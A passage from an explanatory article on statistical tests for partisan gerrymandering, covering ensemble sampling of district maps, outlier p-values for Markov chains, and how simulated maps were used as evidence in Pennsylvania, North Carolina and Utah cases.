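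None of these checks can prove that a chain has mixed, since several chains could all miss the same group of plans.

### Comparing samples with complete lists

On small maps, researchers can list every plan and check a sampler's results against the complete list. A 7 × 7 grid can be divided into seven equal districts in about 150 million ways. Cannon and colleagues found that a million steps of the reversible chain, which took under ten seconds, reproduced the distribution of border lengths almost exactly. Two chains started from very different plans began to agree with each other at about the same point as they began to agree with the complete list, which supports using several starts on larger maps. The chain didn't need to visit most of the plans to be accurate, since it had visited only about 18% of them even after ten billion steps.

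McCartan and Imai listed all 264,500 ways to divide a 6 × 6 grid into three equal districts, and the vote shares in a sample of 400 SMC plans closely matched the correct ones. To meet their R̂ rule, SMC needed about 55 plans per run. A Markov chain that merges and splits districts needed about 560, after 500 warm-up steps, and took 14.5 times as long. On Pennsylvania's congressional map, SMC met the rule after 1,600 plans, while the chain had not met it after 6,300. These comparisons count every step of the chain, even though consecutive plans differ in at most two districts. However, each step takes less computation than a new SMC plan, and analysts can run the chain for millions of steps, as Tapp and colleagues did.

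Montana is a rare example of a state small enough for a complete list of maps. It gained a second House seat after the 2020 census, and its districting commission adopted a plan that split only one of the 56 counties. McKinnie and Szalda-Petree (2024), in *A retrospective analysis of Montana's 2020 congressional redistricting map*, treated the two halves of that county as separate units and ignored most very short shared borders. That left 495,691,401 ways to form two connected districts. In about 30 million of them, each district's population was within 3% of the ideal. The adopted plan separates 11 pairs of neighbouring counties, and 17,083 of those 30 million maps separate fewer than twice that many.

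They compared this list of 17,083 plans with 100,000 plans from GerryChain, a Python package for recombination, and 5,325 plans from the SMC sampler in redist, an R package. The plans in both ensembles were generally more compact than those on the list. Only one plan separates as few as eight pairs of adjacent counties, and recombination draws it about 5.4% of the time, over 900 times as often as if every plan on the list were equally probable. The adopted plan therefore looks unusually compact compared with the list but not with the ensembles.

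The political results were closer but not identical. On a composite of elections from 2016 to 2020, the Democratic vote shares in the adopted districts fell outside the middle half of the list but inside the middle half of the GerryChain ensemble. In another run, the program sometimes accepted plans that broke the limits on population and compactness. Judging by that ensemble, some acceptable plans would have elected a Democrat on the 2022 congressional vote, but none of the 17,083 acceptable plans would have.

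Neither sampler was meant to give every plan the same probability, although McKinnie and Szalda-Petree call the distribution in the list the true one. With only two districts, the formula for recombination is known, and their own calculation from it accounts for the extra compactness. A fair test of the sampler would weight the listed plans by the target distribution, as the two grid studies did. McKinnie and Szalda-Petree also found that removing duplicates from an ensemble brought its compactness closer to the list. This is a poor remedy, because a Markov chain represents a plan's probability by how often it returns to that plan. The Montana comparison does show that a plan can be an outlier under one reasonable distribution and ordinary under another, even when the sampling is accurate.

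### Two software packages in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania has too many possible maps to list completely, and its rules make sampling difficult because they restrict the splitting of 2,570 municipalities as well as 67 counties. Dingus, Zhu and Gonatas (2022) ran both packages on the state's 17 congressional districts and the 203 districts of its lower house in *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses*. Without the splitting rules, 1,000 steps took 475 seconds in GerryChain and 15 seconds in redist's version of the same algorithm. This gap reflects the programming more than the method. In the Virginia speed test, a version of recombination written in Rust produced over 200 times as many plans per second as GerryChain.

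The more serious finding concerns the starting plan. The table gives the average number of Democratic congressional seats when the splitting rules are in force.

| Sampler and starting plan | Votes from 2012–2020 | Votes from 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| GerryChain, from the plan now in use | 9.47 and 9.69 (two runs) | 9.22 |
| GerryChain, from the Republican legislature's plan | 8.66 and 9.02 (two runs) | 8.65 |
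| SMC in redist, no starting plan | 9.22 | 8.71 |

In the GerryChain runs on the 2016–2020 votes, the choice of starting plan changed the average by more than half a seat, so the runs had not mixed. For the lower house, it changed the average by about 2.5 seats in GerryChain and 1.5 in redist's chain. A likely cause in GerryChain is that the researchers enforced the splitting rules by rejecting every proposal that exceeded a fixed number of splits, which left only a few percent of proposals. When they relaxed the limits, the averages moved toward those from plans drawn independently of one another.

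Dingus and colleagues treat a successful SMC run as the standard because it has no starting plan and because they consider its plans uncorrelated. The first reason is sound, but on the second they overlook the copying between rounds, and McCartan and Imai themselves say the plans are not fully independent. SMC also failed to converge for the lower house. Kosuke Imai, serving as an expert witness, avoided this problem by sampling five densely populated regions separately and then joining them to the rest of the state.

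An error of half a seat would not change the conclusion about Ohio's 2025 plan, but it could change the conclusion in a closer case. A report based on one chain from one starting plan would not reveal the error.

### Proofs that sampling can fail

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Najt, DeFord and Solomon (2019), in *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions*, proved that no efficient algorithm can draw all connected two-district plans with equal probability for every possible map, assuming that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no fast randomised method can find. This assumption is widely believed in computer science. On a flat map, the border between two districts corresponds to a closed loop, and the proof constructs artificial maps on which a randomly chosen loop would probably contain the solution to one of these hard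 problems. The result still holds if the two districts must be equal in size. Najt and colleagues also built maps on which the flip walk's mixing time grows exponentially with the size of the map.

These are worst cases, and the precincts of a real state may form a much easier map. The result also doesn't cover the spanning-tree distribution, which recombination approximates. But it does mean that nobody should expect a general guarantee for equal-probability sampling, and the three point out that it is a reason to treat practical methods with some scepticism.

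Recombination has theoretical gaps too. A 6 × 6 grid can be divided into 12 districts of three cells each in 80,092 ways. In two of these plans, no pair of neighbouring districts can be merged and re-split differently, so a chain can neither leave these plans nor reach them from any other. The problem disappears if districts may differ from the ideal size by one cell. Specialists generally believe that recombination can reach every plan of a real state under ordinary population tolerances, but no one has proved it.

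Gold (June 2026) showed in *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* that the reversible chain can also get stuck at a plan that it could in principle leave. The example has three districts on a square grid. Whichever two neighbours the chain merges, the merged region has two large blocks at the ends of a long ladder two cells wide, and a third block joined to the ladder's middle by a thin connection. No block is big enough to be a district, so a balanced cut has to run lengthwise along half of the ladder. This is possible only if the tree contains at most one rung in that half, and random trees nearly always contain more. If each half of the ladder has *m* rungs, the chance of a usable tree is at most about 2 × (8/9)^(*m*/2), which is less than one in eight billion when *m* = 400.

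DeFord, Duchin and Solomon had conjectured that recombination mixes quickly on square grids, but Gold shows that the reversible chain does not when it starts from the worst plan. Ordinary recombination keeps drawing trees until one works, so a single step from that plan would take exponentially long. An analyst who started there would notice at once that the chain was not moving. A bigger worry is that a chain started elsewhere might never reach such plans. The reversible chain moves between any two plans equally often in each direction, so a plan that is very hard to leave is also very hard to enter. Missing these plans would affect a baseline only if together they had a substantial share of the probability and unusual election results. Whether that can happen is an open question. A limit on compactness would not necessarily exclude them, since Gold's plans are moderately compact.

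## Measuring how unusual the enacted map is

An analyst can count how many plans in the ensemble are at least as extreme as the enacted one. If the sampler drew the plans independently, a simple formula turns that count into a probability. The formula can be badly wrong when the plans come from a Markov chain that may not have mixed, and mathematicians have devised other tests for that case.

### The rank test

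A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated "null hypothesis" is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the enacted plan is a random draw from the target distribution. Legislatures don't choose maps at random, but a random draw is a useful standard of comparison because its score depends only on the neutral criteria, political geography and chance.

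Suppose a sampler draws *n* plans independently, and *b* of them have scores at least as extreme as the enacted plan's. Then

p = (1 + *b*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The formula works because, under the null hypothesis, the enacted plan and the sampled plans are interchangeable, as Howes (2023) explains in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*. The enacted plan is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top 1 + *b* of *n* + 1 plans is the fraction above. The added 1 counts the enacted plan itself. Without it, an analyst who found nothing as extreme in 999 draws would report a p-value of zero, even though a plan drawn at random like the others would rank first one time in 1,000. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) derives the same formula for simulated tests in general.

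For the symmetry of Ohio's 2025 plan, *b* was 4 and *n* was 20,000, so the formula gives p = 5 ÷ 20,001, or about 0.00025. The formula doesn't strictly apply, because the plans came from Markov chains and are not independent. The error should be small if the chains have mixed and the analyst keeps only plans that are many steps apart. The chains behind Ohio's minimal ensemble agreed closely, with a largest R̂ of 1.0011 on the measures that Herschlag and colleagues checked, so the p-value is probably about right.

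The error can be large when a chain starts at the enacted plan and stays in its neighbourhood. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2017) gives the example of a walker on a very large circle of numbered positions. The walker starts at a random position and moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise at each step, and its score is the number of its current position. After *k* steps, the chance that the start is still the lowest number visited is about 1/√(2π*k*). For 10,000 steps this is 0.004, but the rank formula gives 0.0001, so an analyst who trusted the formula would raise a false alarm 40 times as often as intended. This happens because the start is one end of the walk, and a random walk is much more likely to have its lowest point at an end than at any given place in the middle.

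### A test that does not require mixing

Chikina, Frieze and Pegden found a way to correct for this. They call a plan an ε-outlier on a walk if at most a fraction ε of the plans on the walk, counting the plan itself, have scores at least as extreme as its own. They proved that if any reversible chain starts from a random draw from its stationary distribution and runs for a fixed number of steps, the probability that the starting plan is an ε-outlier is at most √(2ε).

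To use the theorem, an analyst runs the chain from the enacted plan, observes ε, and reports √(2ε) as the p-value. If only one plan in 100 million on the walk is as extreme as the enacted plan, ε is 10⁻⁸ and the p-value is √(2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The square root makes the p-value much larger than ε, so to reach p = 0.001, the enacted plan must be more extreme than all but one in two million of the plans on the walk. The circle example shows that no test of this form can do much better for every chain. But the test is valid even if the chain doesn't mix or can't reach every plan.

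The test works because a reversible chain cannot have many local outliers, meaning plans that are more extreme than nearly everything around them. The proof is short when the starting plan has the single most extreme score on the walk:

1. Let *q*(σ) be the chance that this happens on a walk of *k* steps from a particular plan σ, and let *q* be the average of *q*(σ) over all plans, weighted by the stationary distribution.
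2. Now suppose σ appears partway through a walk of *k* steps. Because the chain is reversible, the part before σ, read backwards, is just another walk from σ.
3. The plan is the most extreme on the whole walk if it is the most extreme on both parts. Neither part has more than *k* steps, so the chance of this is at least *q*(σ)².
4. The average of *q*(σ)² is at least *q*², since an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Each of the *k* + 1 positions on the walk therefore has a chance of at least *q*² of holding the most extreme plan.
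5. Only one position can hold it, so (*k* + 1) × *q*² is at most 1, and *q* is at most 1/√(*k* + 1).

In the general case, a few plans on each side of σ may match or beat its score. Allowing for both sides produces the 2 in √(2ε).

### Pennsylvania and Wisconsin

The three mathematicians tried the test on Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional plan. In 2012, Republican candidates for the House had won 48.77% of the state's vote and 13 of its 18 seats. The chain was a flip walk on about 9,000 precincts, adjusted so that all valid plans were equally probable, and each run took 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion. They used four different compactness limits and two scores based on the 2012 presidential vote. One score was the variance of the Democratic share across districts, which packing tends to increase. The other was the mean-median difference, which is the Democratic share in the median district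 minus the average share.

Chikina and colleagues report p-values from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, although their supplement also lists one of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. In the run with the smallest p-value, the enacted plan had a higher variance than every other plan on the walk. Even after a trillion steps, several districts had not left their original part of the state. The chain had clearly not mixed, so it could not show how many seats each party would win under a typical plan.

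Pegden later testified for the plan's challengers. For his report, *Pennsylvania's Congressional districting is an outlier* (2017), he repeated the test with added constraints. Some runs preserved every county that the enacted plan had kept intact, some froze a district where a racial minority was the majority, and some halved the population tolerance to 1%. Across the eight runs, the p-values for the mean-median difference ranged from 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2018), in *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map*, got p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0008 for the Wisconsin plan that had also been an outlier in a full ensemble.

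Pegden concludes that small changes quickly removed the Pennsylvania plan's bias because somebody had "carefully crafted" it, and that political geography could not mathematically have caused this result. The theorem shows that no state's geography can make such a fragile bias typical of its plans, but a mapmaker may still have had an innocent aim that the constraints omit. If a mapmaker keeps cities whole, for instance, random swaps will break the cities up and disperse their Democratic voters, so the plan's Republican lean may be fragile too. The runs that preserved counties partly answer this objection in Pennsylvania.

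### Local and global outliers

Pegden also called the plan a gross outlier in partisan bias "among the set of all possible districtings". Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo, in *Understanding Significance Tests from a Non-Mixing Markov Chain for Partisan Gerrymandering Claims*, objected that most readers would take this to mean a global outlier, a plan whose score is extreme among all valid plans. The test detects local outliers, and a plan can be either kind of outlier without being the other.

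They demonstrated this with 25 Florida precincts, which can form three connected districts of roughly equal population in 927 ways. One flip walk visited 486 of these plans and could never reach some others with higher scores. A plan with a score of 0.16 would look extreme compared with only the plans in such a region, but it is ordinary among all 927. Another walk moved back and forth between two plans because no single flip led from either of them to a third. If two isolated plans like these had scores near 0.23, the test would miss them even though both would be outliers among all the plans.

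Chikina, Frieze and Pegden replied in *Understanding Our Markov Chain Significance Test* (2019) that the examples show only that their test is a different one, as they had said from the start. Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo then clarified in a *Rejoinder* that they accepted the theorem and were not challenging its use as a test for gerrymandering. By then the disagreement was mostly about wording. The p-value for Pennsylvania is an upper bound on how often a randomly drawn plan would stand out so sharply from its neighbours, but showing whether the enacted plan's bias is large for the state requires a sample from the whole reference set.

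### Recovering the lost precision

The statisticians Julian Besag and Peter Clifford published a stronger test in 1989, but Chikina, Frieze and Pegden did not know about it when they wrote their 2017 paper. In Besag and Clifford's serial test, the analyst chooses a random whole number *h* between 0 and *k*, then runs one walk of *h* steps and another of *k* − *h* steps, both from the enacted plan. The two walks join at that plan to form a single walk of *k* steps, with the enacted plan at a random position. At most a fraction ε of the positions on any walk can hold ε-outliers, so the p-value is ε. An observation of ε = 10⁻⁸ gives p = 10⁻⁸, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ under the square-root test.

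Their parallel test suits an analyst with many computers. The chain runs from the enacted plan to another plan, called the hub, and many separate walks of the same length then start from there. Under the null hypothesis, the enacted plan is equivalent to the endpoint of one more such walk, so the analyst can rank it among the other endpoints and apply the ordinary formula. Neither test requires the chain to mix. However, Howes shows that adding more walks to the parallel test doesn't necessarily bring its p-value closer to the enacted plan's true rarity. If the walks are short, the result depends on which hub the chain happened to reach.

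In some states, the same number of steps can yield many more plans for comparison. North Carolina's courts require mapmakers to divide the counties into groups and draw each group's districts separately, and the state Senate has 29 groups. Any plan for one group can be combined with any plan for another, so 3,000 steps, split evenly among three groups, yield about a billion combined plans. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) proved in *Separating Effect from Significance in Markov Chain Tests* that a version of the serial test remains valid for these combinations.

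### Separating the size of an effect from confidence in it

All these p-values mix how unusual the enacted plan is with how sure the analyst can be that it is unusual. They are also calculated as if someone had drawn the plan at random. The 2019 paper avoids both problems by defining an (ε, α)-outlier.

For a fixed walk length, let *q*(σ) now be the chance that plan σ is an ε-outlier on a random walk that starts from it. The enacted plan is an (ε, α)-outlier if its value of *q* is in the top fraction α (alpha) of all plans, weighted by the stationary distribution. This is a property of the plan and the chain, regardless of who drew the plan or why. The only randomness left is in the walks that the analyst runs.

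Suppose the plan is not an (ε, α)-outlier. Then plans with a total probability of at least α have a *q* as high as the enacted plan's, so the average of *q*² over all plans is at least α times the square of the enacted plan's *q*. By an argument like the earlier proof, that average is also at most 2ε. The enacted plan's *q* can therefore be no more than √(2ε/α). If the analyst runs *m* independent walks, the probability that the plan is an ε-outlier on every one of them is at most

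(2ε/α)^(*m*/2)

With ε = 10⁻⁶, α = 10⁻³ and *m* = 10, 2ε/α is 0.002, and its fifth power is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the plan were a one-in-a-million outlier on all ten walks, an analyst could be nearly certain that it was among the most fragile 0.1% of plans. More walks would increase the certainty without changing the claim. The same ten walks support a stronger claim with less confidence. With α = 10⁻⁵, the bound rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

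### Choosing a score

Any score is valid in these tests if the analyst fixes it in advance, but scores differ greatly in what they detect. In the earlier example of five districts with 100 voters each, party B has 200 of the 500 voters.

| Who draws the lines | B's voters in each district | Seats for B | Mean-median difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 23, 24, 51, 51, 51 | 3 | +11 |
| B's opponents, packing and cracking | 27, 27, 28, 28, 90 | 1 | −12 |
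| B's opponents, cracking evenly | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 |

The mean-median difference detects the first two gerrymanders but is zero for the third, which is the worst for B. Seat counts, which are what voters and courts care about, detect all three, but they change abruptly. If two of B's voters in each of its three winning districts switched sides, B would drop from three seats to none.

Ordered district margins, the rank-by-rank comparison used for Ohio, avoid both problems. They show where packing and cracking occur and how narrowly each district is won, but they don't produce a single number.

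Seat counts change abruptly, which is a particular problem for tests based on small changes because most flips leave every seat with the same party. In *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*, Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects a test's power, the share of biased plans that it detects. They used the 2012 and 2016 presidential votes to generate North Carolina congressional plans that were biased on one of five scores. They then ran the (ε, α) test on random samples of these plans, with 32 walks of 200,000 flips for each plan, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.05.

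| Score | What it measures | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan Gini | Asymmetry between the parties, averaged over all possible vote shares | 0.98 |
| Efficiency gap | Difference between the parties' wasted votes | 0.76 |
| Mean-median difference | Gap between the median and the average district | 0.62 |
| Safe seats | Seats that a party is very unlikely to lose | 0.10 |
| Partisan bias | Share of seats beyond half that a party would win with half the vote | 0.005 |

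The test almost never detected bias in the two scores at the bottom, which can take only a few values. The choice of party and election made no significant difference. The false alarm rate was 2% for the efficiency gap and zero for the other scores. An "ordinary" result from this test is therefore weak evidence that a plan is fair, especially if the score was a count of seats.

These figures could be too high or too low for real cases. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their plans were much more biased than real gerrymanders, which makes detection easier. But they calculated p-values from an approximate bound that requires a plan to be an outlier on at least 16 of the 32 walks. The exact formula, which the 2019 paper recommends when there are few walks, requires only 11. Their suggestion that about 248 steps per walk would be enough is probably a mistake, because they measured steps in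 thousands when fitting that figure.

### Choosing the elections

A score also depends on which votes the analyst uses. New Hampshire is a good test because its voters often split their tickets. On the same day in 2020, they re-elected the Republican governor, Chris Sununu, by over 30 points and preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 7. In *Free Elections in the Free State*, McWhorter and DeFord (2025) sampled millions of plans for the 24-seat state Senate and the five-seat Executive Council, an elected body that works alongside the governor. They scored the plans with votes from eight elections between 2012 and 2020. The table shows which party the enacted plans favoured relative to the ensembles.

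| Score | Close elections | Landslides |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Republicans | Neither party, or Democrats |
| Efficiency gap | Republicans | Neither party, or Democrats |
| Mean-median difference | Republicans | Republicans |

An expert who used only the 2020 race for governor could testify that the Council map helps Democrats, while one who used the 2016 presidential race could testify that the same map helps Republicans. The Council's second district combines Hanover, Keene and Concord and is so packed with Democrats that a Democrat carried it even in the vote that re-elected Sununu. Packing these voters together leaves the other districts slightly more Republican, which wins Republicans seats in a close election. A Democratic landslide can overcome those thin margins, as happened in Ohio in 2026.

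The close elections deserve more weight because district lines are most likely to decide who controls a chamber when the vote is close. When Republicans narrowly won the statewide vote for governor in 2016, the Senate plan gave them a large majority of seats. When Democrats narrowly won the presidential vote in 2016 and 2020, Republicans still had a majority. However, both enacted plans separate more pairs of neighbouring precincts than the sampled plans do, so some of the difference could arise because the sampler is weighted toward compact districts.

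The elections most relevant to mapmakers' intent are those whose results they had when they drew the lines. Herschlag and colleagues report these separately for Ohio. In all but two of the contests before 2021, the third- to fifth-most Democratic districts of the 2021 plan held a larger share of the state's Republican voters than the districts of the same rank in 98% of the sampled plans. The 2022 plan passed the same threshold in every earlier contest.

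### Testing many things at once

Every extra score or election gives an ordinary plan another chance to look extreme. Ohio's 15 ranks and 31 contests make 465 possible comparisons of district margins. If an analyst flagged any result in the most extreme 1%, a randomly drawn plan would receive between four and five flags on average. The same voters live in the same places from one election to the next, so the flags would tend to cluster, and the 31 contests are not independent pieces of evidence.

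Choosing a score after seeing the enacted plan creates the same problem, even if the expert reports only one result. An expert who admits to trying 20 scores can apply a standard correction by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, but nobody can correct for undisclosed attempts. Chikina and colleagues therefore chose two simple scores that were already in common use before Pennsylvania adopted its plan. They argue that their several definitions of compactness need no correction, because the plan was an outlier under all of them. This is sound if the reader relies on the largest p-value, 3.7 × 10⁻⁴.

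Repeating the square-root test until one walk gives an impressive result is also a form of multiple testing. The (ε, α) test uses repeated walks legitimately, but the analyst can't choose both ε and α freely after looking at the results. Chikina and colleagues suggest setting ε to the largest value observed on any of the *m* walks, which removes the choice and needs no correction.

### Rare results and large ones

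A tiny p-value doesn't mean that a gerrymander is large. The largest and smallest p-values for Pennsylvania differ by a factor of more than 450, even though they are for the same plan under the same compactness rule and differ only in how plans were scored. The p-value also depends on the length of the run. Once the chain has left the enacted plan's neighbourhood and no longer reaches plans as extreme, every further step lowers ε. Running the chain four times as long then halves the p-value, even though the map is the same.

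The size of the effect needs its own measure, preferably in seats or percentage points. Pegden reports that the bias score in Pennsylvania fell by at least half during his runs, which indicates the size of the effect better than the p-values do. As a share of seats, the effect of Ohio's 2025 plan when applied to the 2018 vote for governor (four seats out of 15) was much larger than that of Wisconsin's plan (five out of 99). An effect can also be large without being rare, like that of the three rows in the nine-cell state.

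## Using simulated maps to prove partisan intent in court

Laws against gerrymandering often forbid partisan intent as well as partisan effect. Under such laws, a challenger who has shown that a plan is an outlier must then persuade a judge that the people who drew it meant to favour a party.

### From outlier to intent

The argument is that plans drawn under the neutral criteria almost never favour the party as much as the enacted plan does, so the mapmakers probably didn't follow those criteria alone. The last step is to conclude that they also wanted to help the party.

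Inferring partisan intent from simulated maps is wrong if the mapmakers had an innocent aim that the analyst left out, such as keeping a river valley in one district. An expert can add a criterion and draw a new ensemble, but only after somebody has suggested it. One common suggestion is protecting incumbents. Courts have often let mapmakers avoid putting two sitting members in the same district, which ties the new lines to the old ones. If the old lines were a gerrymander, protecting incumbents preserves part of it, so it is doubtful whether this criterion is neutral.

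The second step can fail by chance. If the 44 states that elect more than one House member each picked a plan at random from neutral alternatives, there would be a 36% chance that at least one plan fell in the most extreme 1% for its state. A p-value of 1% is therefore weaker evidence when critics have searched the whole country for a bad map than when they already had reason to suspect one legislature.

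A different mistake is to misread the p-value itself. If 1% of neutral plans are as extreme as the enacted one, it does not follow that the enacted plan has a 1% chance of being neutral. Lawyers know this confusion as the prosecutor's fallacy. Getting from the first probability to the second requires Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds of intent afterwards = odds of intent beforehand × (chance of such a plan under partisan drawing ÷ chance under neutral drawing)

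Suppose 1% of neutral plans are this extreme and partisan mapmakers would produce such a plan 50% of the time. Seeing such a plan then multiplies the odds of partisan intent by 50. If the odds were 1 to 10 beforehand, they become 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If they were 1 to 100, they become 1 to 2, and intent is still less likely than not. Only the 1% comes from the ensemble. The 50% is a guess about how partisan mapmakers behave, and the starting odds must come from other evidence, such as who controlled the process and what they said.

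The ensemble may lack a criterion that honest mapmakers would have followed, which limits what even a very rare result can prove. Suppose a plan is one in a hundred in the ensemble, but there is a 10% chance that honest mapmakers would have followed a missing rule that produces such a plan half the time. The chance of the plan without partisan intent is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If partisan mapmakers would also produce such a plan half the time, the result multiplies the odds of partisan intent by about 8.5 instead of 50. Even if the plan were one in a million in the ensemble, the multiplier would rise only to 10. Once a plan is this rare, a challenger strengthens the case more by ruling out other explanations than by drawing more maps.

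### Two experts in Pennsylvania

The challengers to Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional plan tried to rule out in advance the explanation that protecting incumbents had produced its Republican advantage. Jowei Chen, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, generated two sets of 500 plans for them. Plans in the first set had compact, connected districts of equal population and divided few counties and municipalities. Plans in the second set also protected as many incumbents as the enacted plan had. Based on past votes, Republicans would win 13 of the 18 seats under the enacted plan and fewer than 13 under every one of the 1,000 simulated plans. The enacted plan also divided 28 counties, while no plan in the first set divided more than 16.

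Wendy Tam Cho, who testified for the legislature's leaders, objected that nobody had shown that Chen's program drew a random sample of lawful plans. The trial judge did not find her criticism credible, but it has some statistical merit. If a program favours certain plans for unknown reasons, the share of its plans with a given result is not the probability of that result under any stated rule.

Pegden's evidence did not have this weakness, because the √(2ε) theorem holds even for a chain that has not mixed. Cho objected in print that his test detects only local outliers. Chen's simulations partly addressed this objection, since they compared the enacted plan with very different ones. Each expert's work therefore covered a weakness in the other's, but neither could rule out the influence of an aim that both had left out.

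The trial judge found that Republicans had drawn the plan to gain an advantage, but he saw no legal standard for deciding how much advantage was too much. In *League of Women Voters v. Commonwealth* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found a standard in the state constitution's guarantee of free and equal elections. It held that mapmakers may not subordinate criteria such as compactness and keeping counties whole to partisan advantage. The justices relied heavily on Chen's evidence, which covered the plan's violations of those criteria as well as its effect on seats. They then imposed a new map, and that November each party won nine seats.

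### North Carolina and the end of federal claims

David Lewis had openly stated that the 2016 North Carolina plan aimed for ten Republican seats, so nobody had to infer intent. The simulations showed that this aim had changed the result. Chen drew 3,000 plans, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the enacted plan. Mattingly found ten Republican seats in fewer than 1% of more than 24,000 plans. A federal court struck the plan down in 2018.

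The US Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to four in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), holding that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. Chief Justice John Roberts did not dispute that the plan was highly partisan, but he wrote that the Constitution gives judges no standard for deciding how much partisanship is too much.

Justice Elena Kagan proposed in dissent that courts use each state's own criteria as the baseline and strike down extreme outliers. Roberts replied that those criteria vary from state to state and year to year, so they cannot define a violation of the federal Constitution. He also asked how far from the median map a plan would have to be to be unconstitutional. An ensemble can show that a plan lies in the most extreme 1%, but someone still has to decide whether the legal limit is 1%, 5% or two seats.

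Roberts added that state statutes and constitutions could supply the missing standards, and the Utah trial judge Dianna Gibson (2025) quoted that passage in *Ruling and Order* when she applied Utah law. This protection depends on the state's judges. North Carolina's highest court struck down a congressional plan under the state constitution in 2022. An election then changed the court's majority, and in 2023 the new majority held that the state's courts could not decide partisan gerrymandering claims either.

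### Utah's Map C

In 2018, Utah voters passed Proposition 4, which forbids plans that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party, ranks the neutral criteria by priority, and bars mapmakers from considering partisan data while drawing. The legislature repealed it in 2020. It then adopted a plan that divided Salt Lake County among all four congressional districts, and Republicans won every seat in 2022 and 2024. In August 2025, Judge Gibson ruled the repeal unconstitutional and blocked that plan. The legislature passed a replacement, known as Map C, on October 6. After a two-day hearing, she rejected Map C and adopted a plan the challengers had proposed.

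About 34% of voters in Utah's statewide elections vote Democratic, and many of them live in northern Salt Lake County. Chen, testifying again for the challengers, drew 10,000 plans with a sequential Monte Carlo sampler that applied Proposition 4's criteria in their order of priority. Every plan had districts of exactly equal population and only three county divisions, the fewest possible. Nearly all contained a district in northern Salt Lake County that was between 42% and 46% Republican.

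Map C instead split that area between two districts. Its least Republican district was 56.1% Republican, a higher share than in the least Republican district of 99.97% of Chen's plans. Only six or seven of the 10,000 plans (Gibson gives both figures) had four Republican districts, as Map C did. The vote shares in Map C's districts were also more alike than in 99.96% of the simulated plans, which is a sign of cracking.

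The two adverbs in Proposition 4 require different kinds of proof. For "unduly", Gibson adopted the Ohio Supreme Court's 2022 definition, under which a plan unduly favours a party if the party's advantage exceeds what the neutral criteria would produce given the state's political geography. An ensemble measures this directly, so nobody has to guess what the mapmakers intended.

"Purposefully" does require an inference about their thoughts, and here she committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Because over 99.94% of the plans had a Democratic district, she concluded that the odds were below 1 in 1,000 that neutral criteria alone had created Map C's partisan skew. But that figure is the chance that neutral drawing would produce such a plan. To turn it into odds of intent, Bayes' rule also requires the starting odds of intent and the chance that partisan mapmakers would produce such a plan. With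 the values assumed earlier (1 to 10 and 50%), the result would be about 70 to 1 in favour of intent, which is still strong evidence, provided that Chen's ensemble is the right baseline.

### Ensembles that disagreed

The legislature's experts used other baselines. Sean Trende, an elections analyst who had also drawn Map C, used two ensembles of his own and one from the ALARM Project, a group of political scientists affiliated with Harvard. Michael Barber, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, produced another ensemble.

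| Ensemble | Number of plans | Share with four Republican districts | Main faults that Gibson found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 10,000 | 0.07% | None |
| Trende, "Base" set | 100,000 | 40% | Ignored the borders of several counties, including Salt Lake; nearly half the plans had disconnected districts |
| ALARM Project | 6,000 | 55% | Followed the criteria of the law that had replaced Proposition 4 |
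| Barber | 50,000 | About half | Set no limit on dividing Salt Lake County |

A plan with four Republican districts is ordinary in Trende's Base set. Under Bayes' rule, starting odds of 1 to 10 would rise only to about 1 to 8, compared with 70 to 1 on Chen's figures. The disagreement was mainly about which rules the programs had followed, and refining the significance test could not have settled it.

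The treatment of Salt Lake County mattered most. When district lines ignore county borders, each district tends to resemble the state, and Utah as a whole is Republican. Barber's program counted splits in the other 28 counties but not in Salt Lake. As a result, 63.6% of his plans split the county among four districts, while fewer than 2% split it between two, the fewest possible. His first report said the program minimised county splits and did not mention the exception, which he later described as intentional.

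Gibson also faulted Barber's ensemble for repetition. Only 14,668 of the 50,000 plans were distinct, and one appeared 113 times in a row. Some repetition is normal in a Markov chain, but this much suggests that the sampler was barely moving between plans. Trende himself testified that a population limit as tight as Barber's leaves too few options, because the software can assign only whole precincts.

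Trende fairly objected that Chen's plans were more compact than real mapmakers would aim for. Chen responded by using Trende's own simulations. He discarded the plans with more than four county divisions, the number in Map C, and compared Map C with the rest. Its least Republican district now fell outside the middle 95% of plans. The faults in the Base set also consistently favored Republicans. Four Republican districts appeared in 34.5% of the plans whose districts were all connected and in 75% of those with four disconnected districts.

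A small experiment with Map C supports the same conclusion. Kassra Oskooii, a political scientist working for the challengers, redrew the map to divide one city instead of three and to remove an extra division of Utah County, using software that contained no partisan data. About 85% of residents stayed in the same district, but the Republican share in the least Republican district dropped from 56% to about 47%. The revision shows that the legislature could have followed the rules more closely with modest changes and without eliminating a Democratic seat. It does not prove that following the rules would always have created one, because another mapmaker could have repaired the splits differently.

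### Other evidence of purpose

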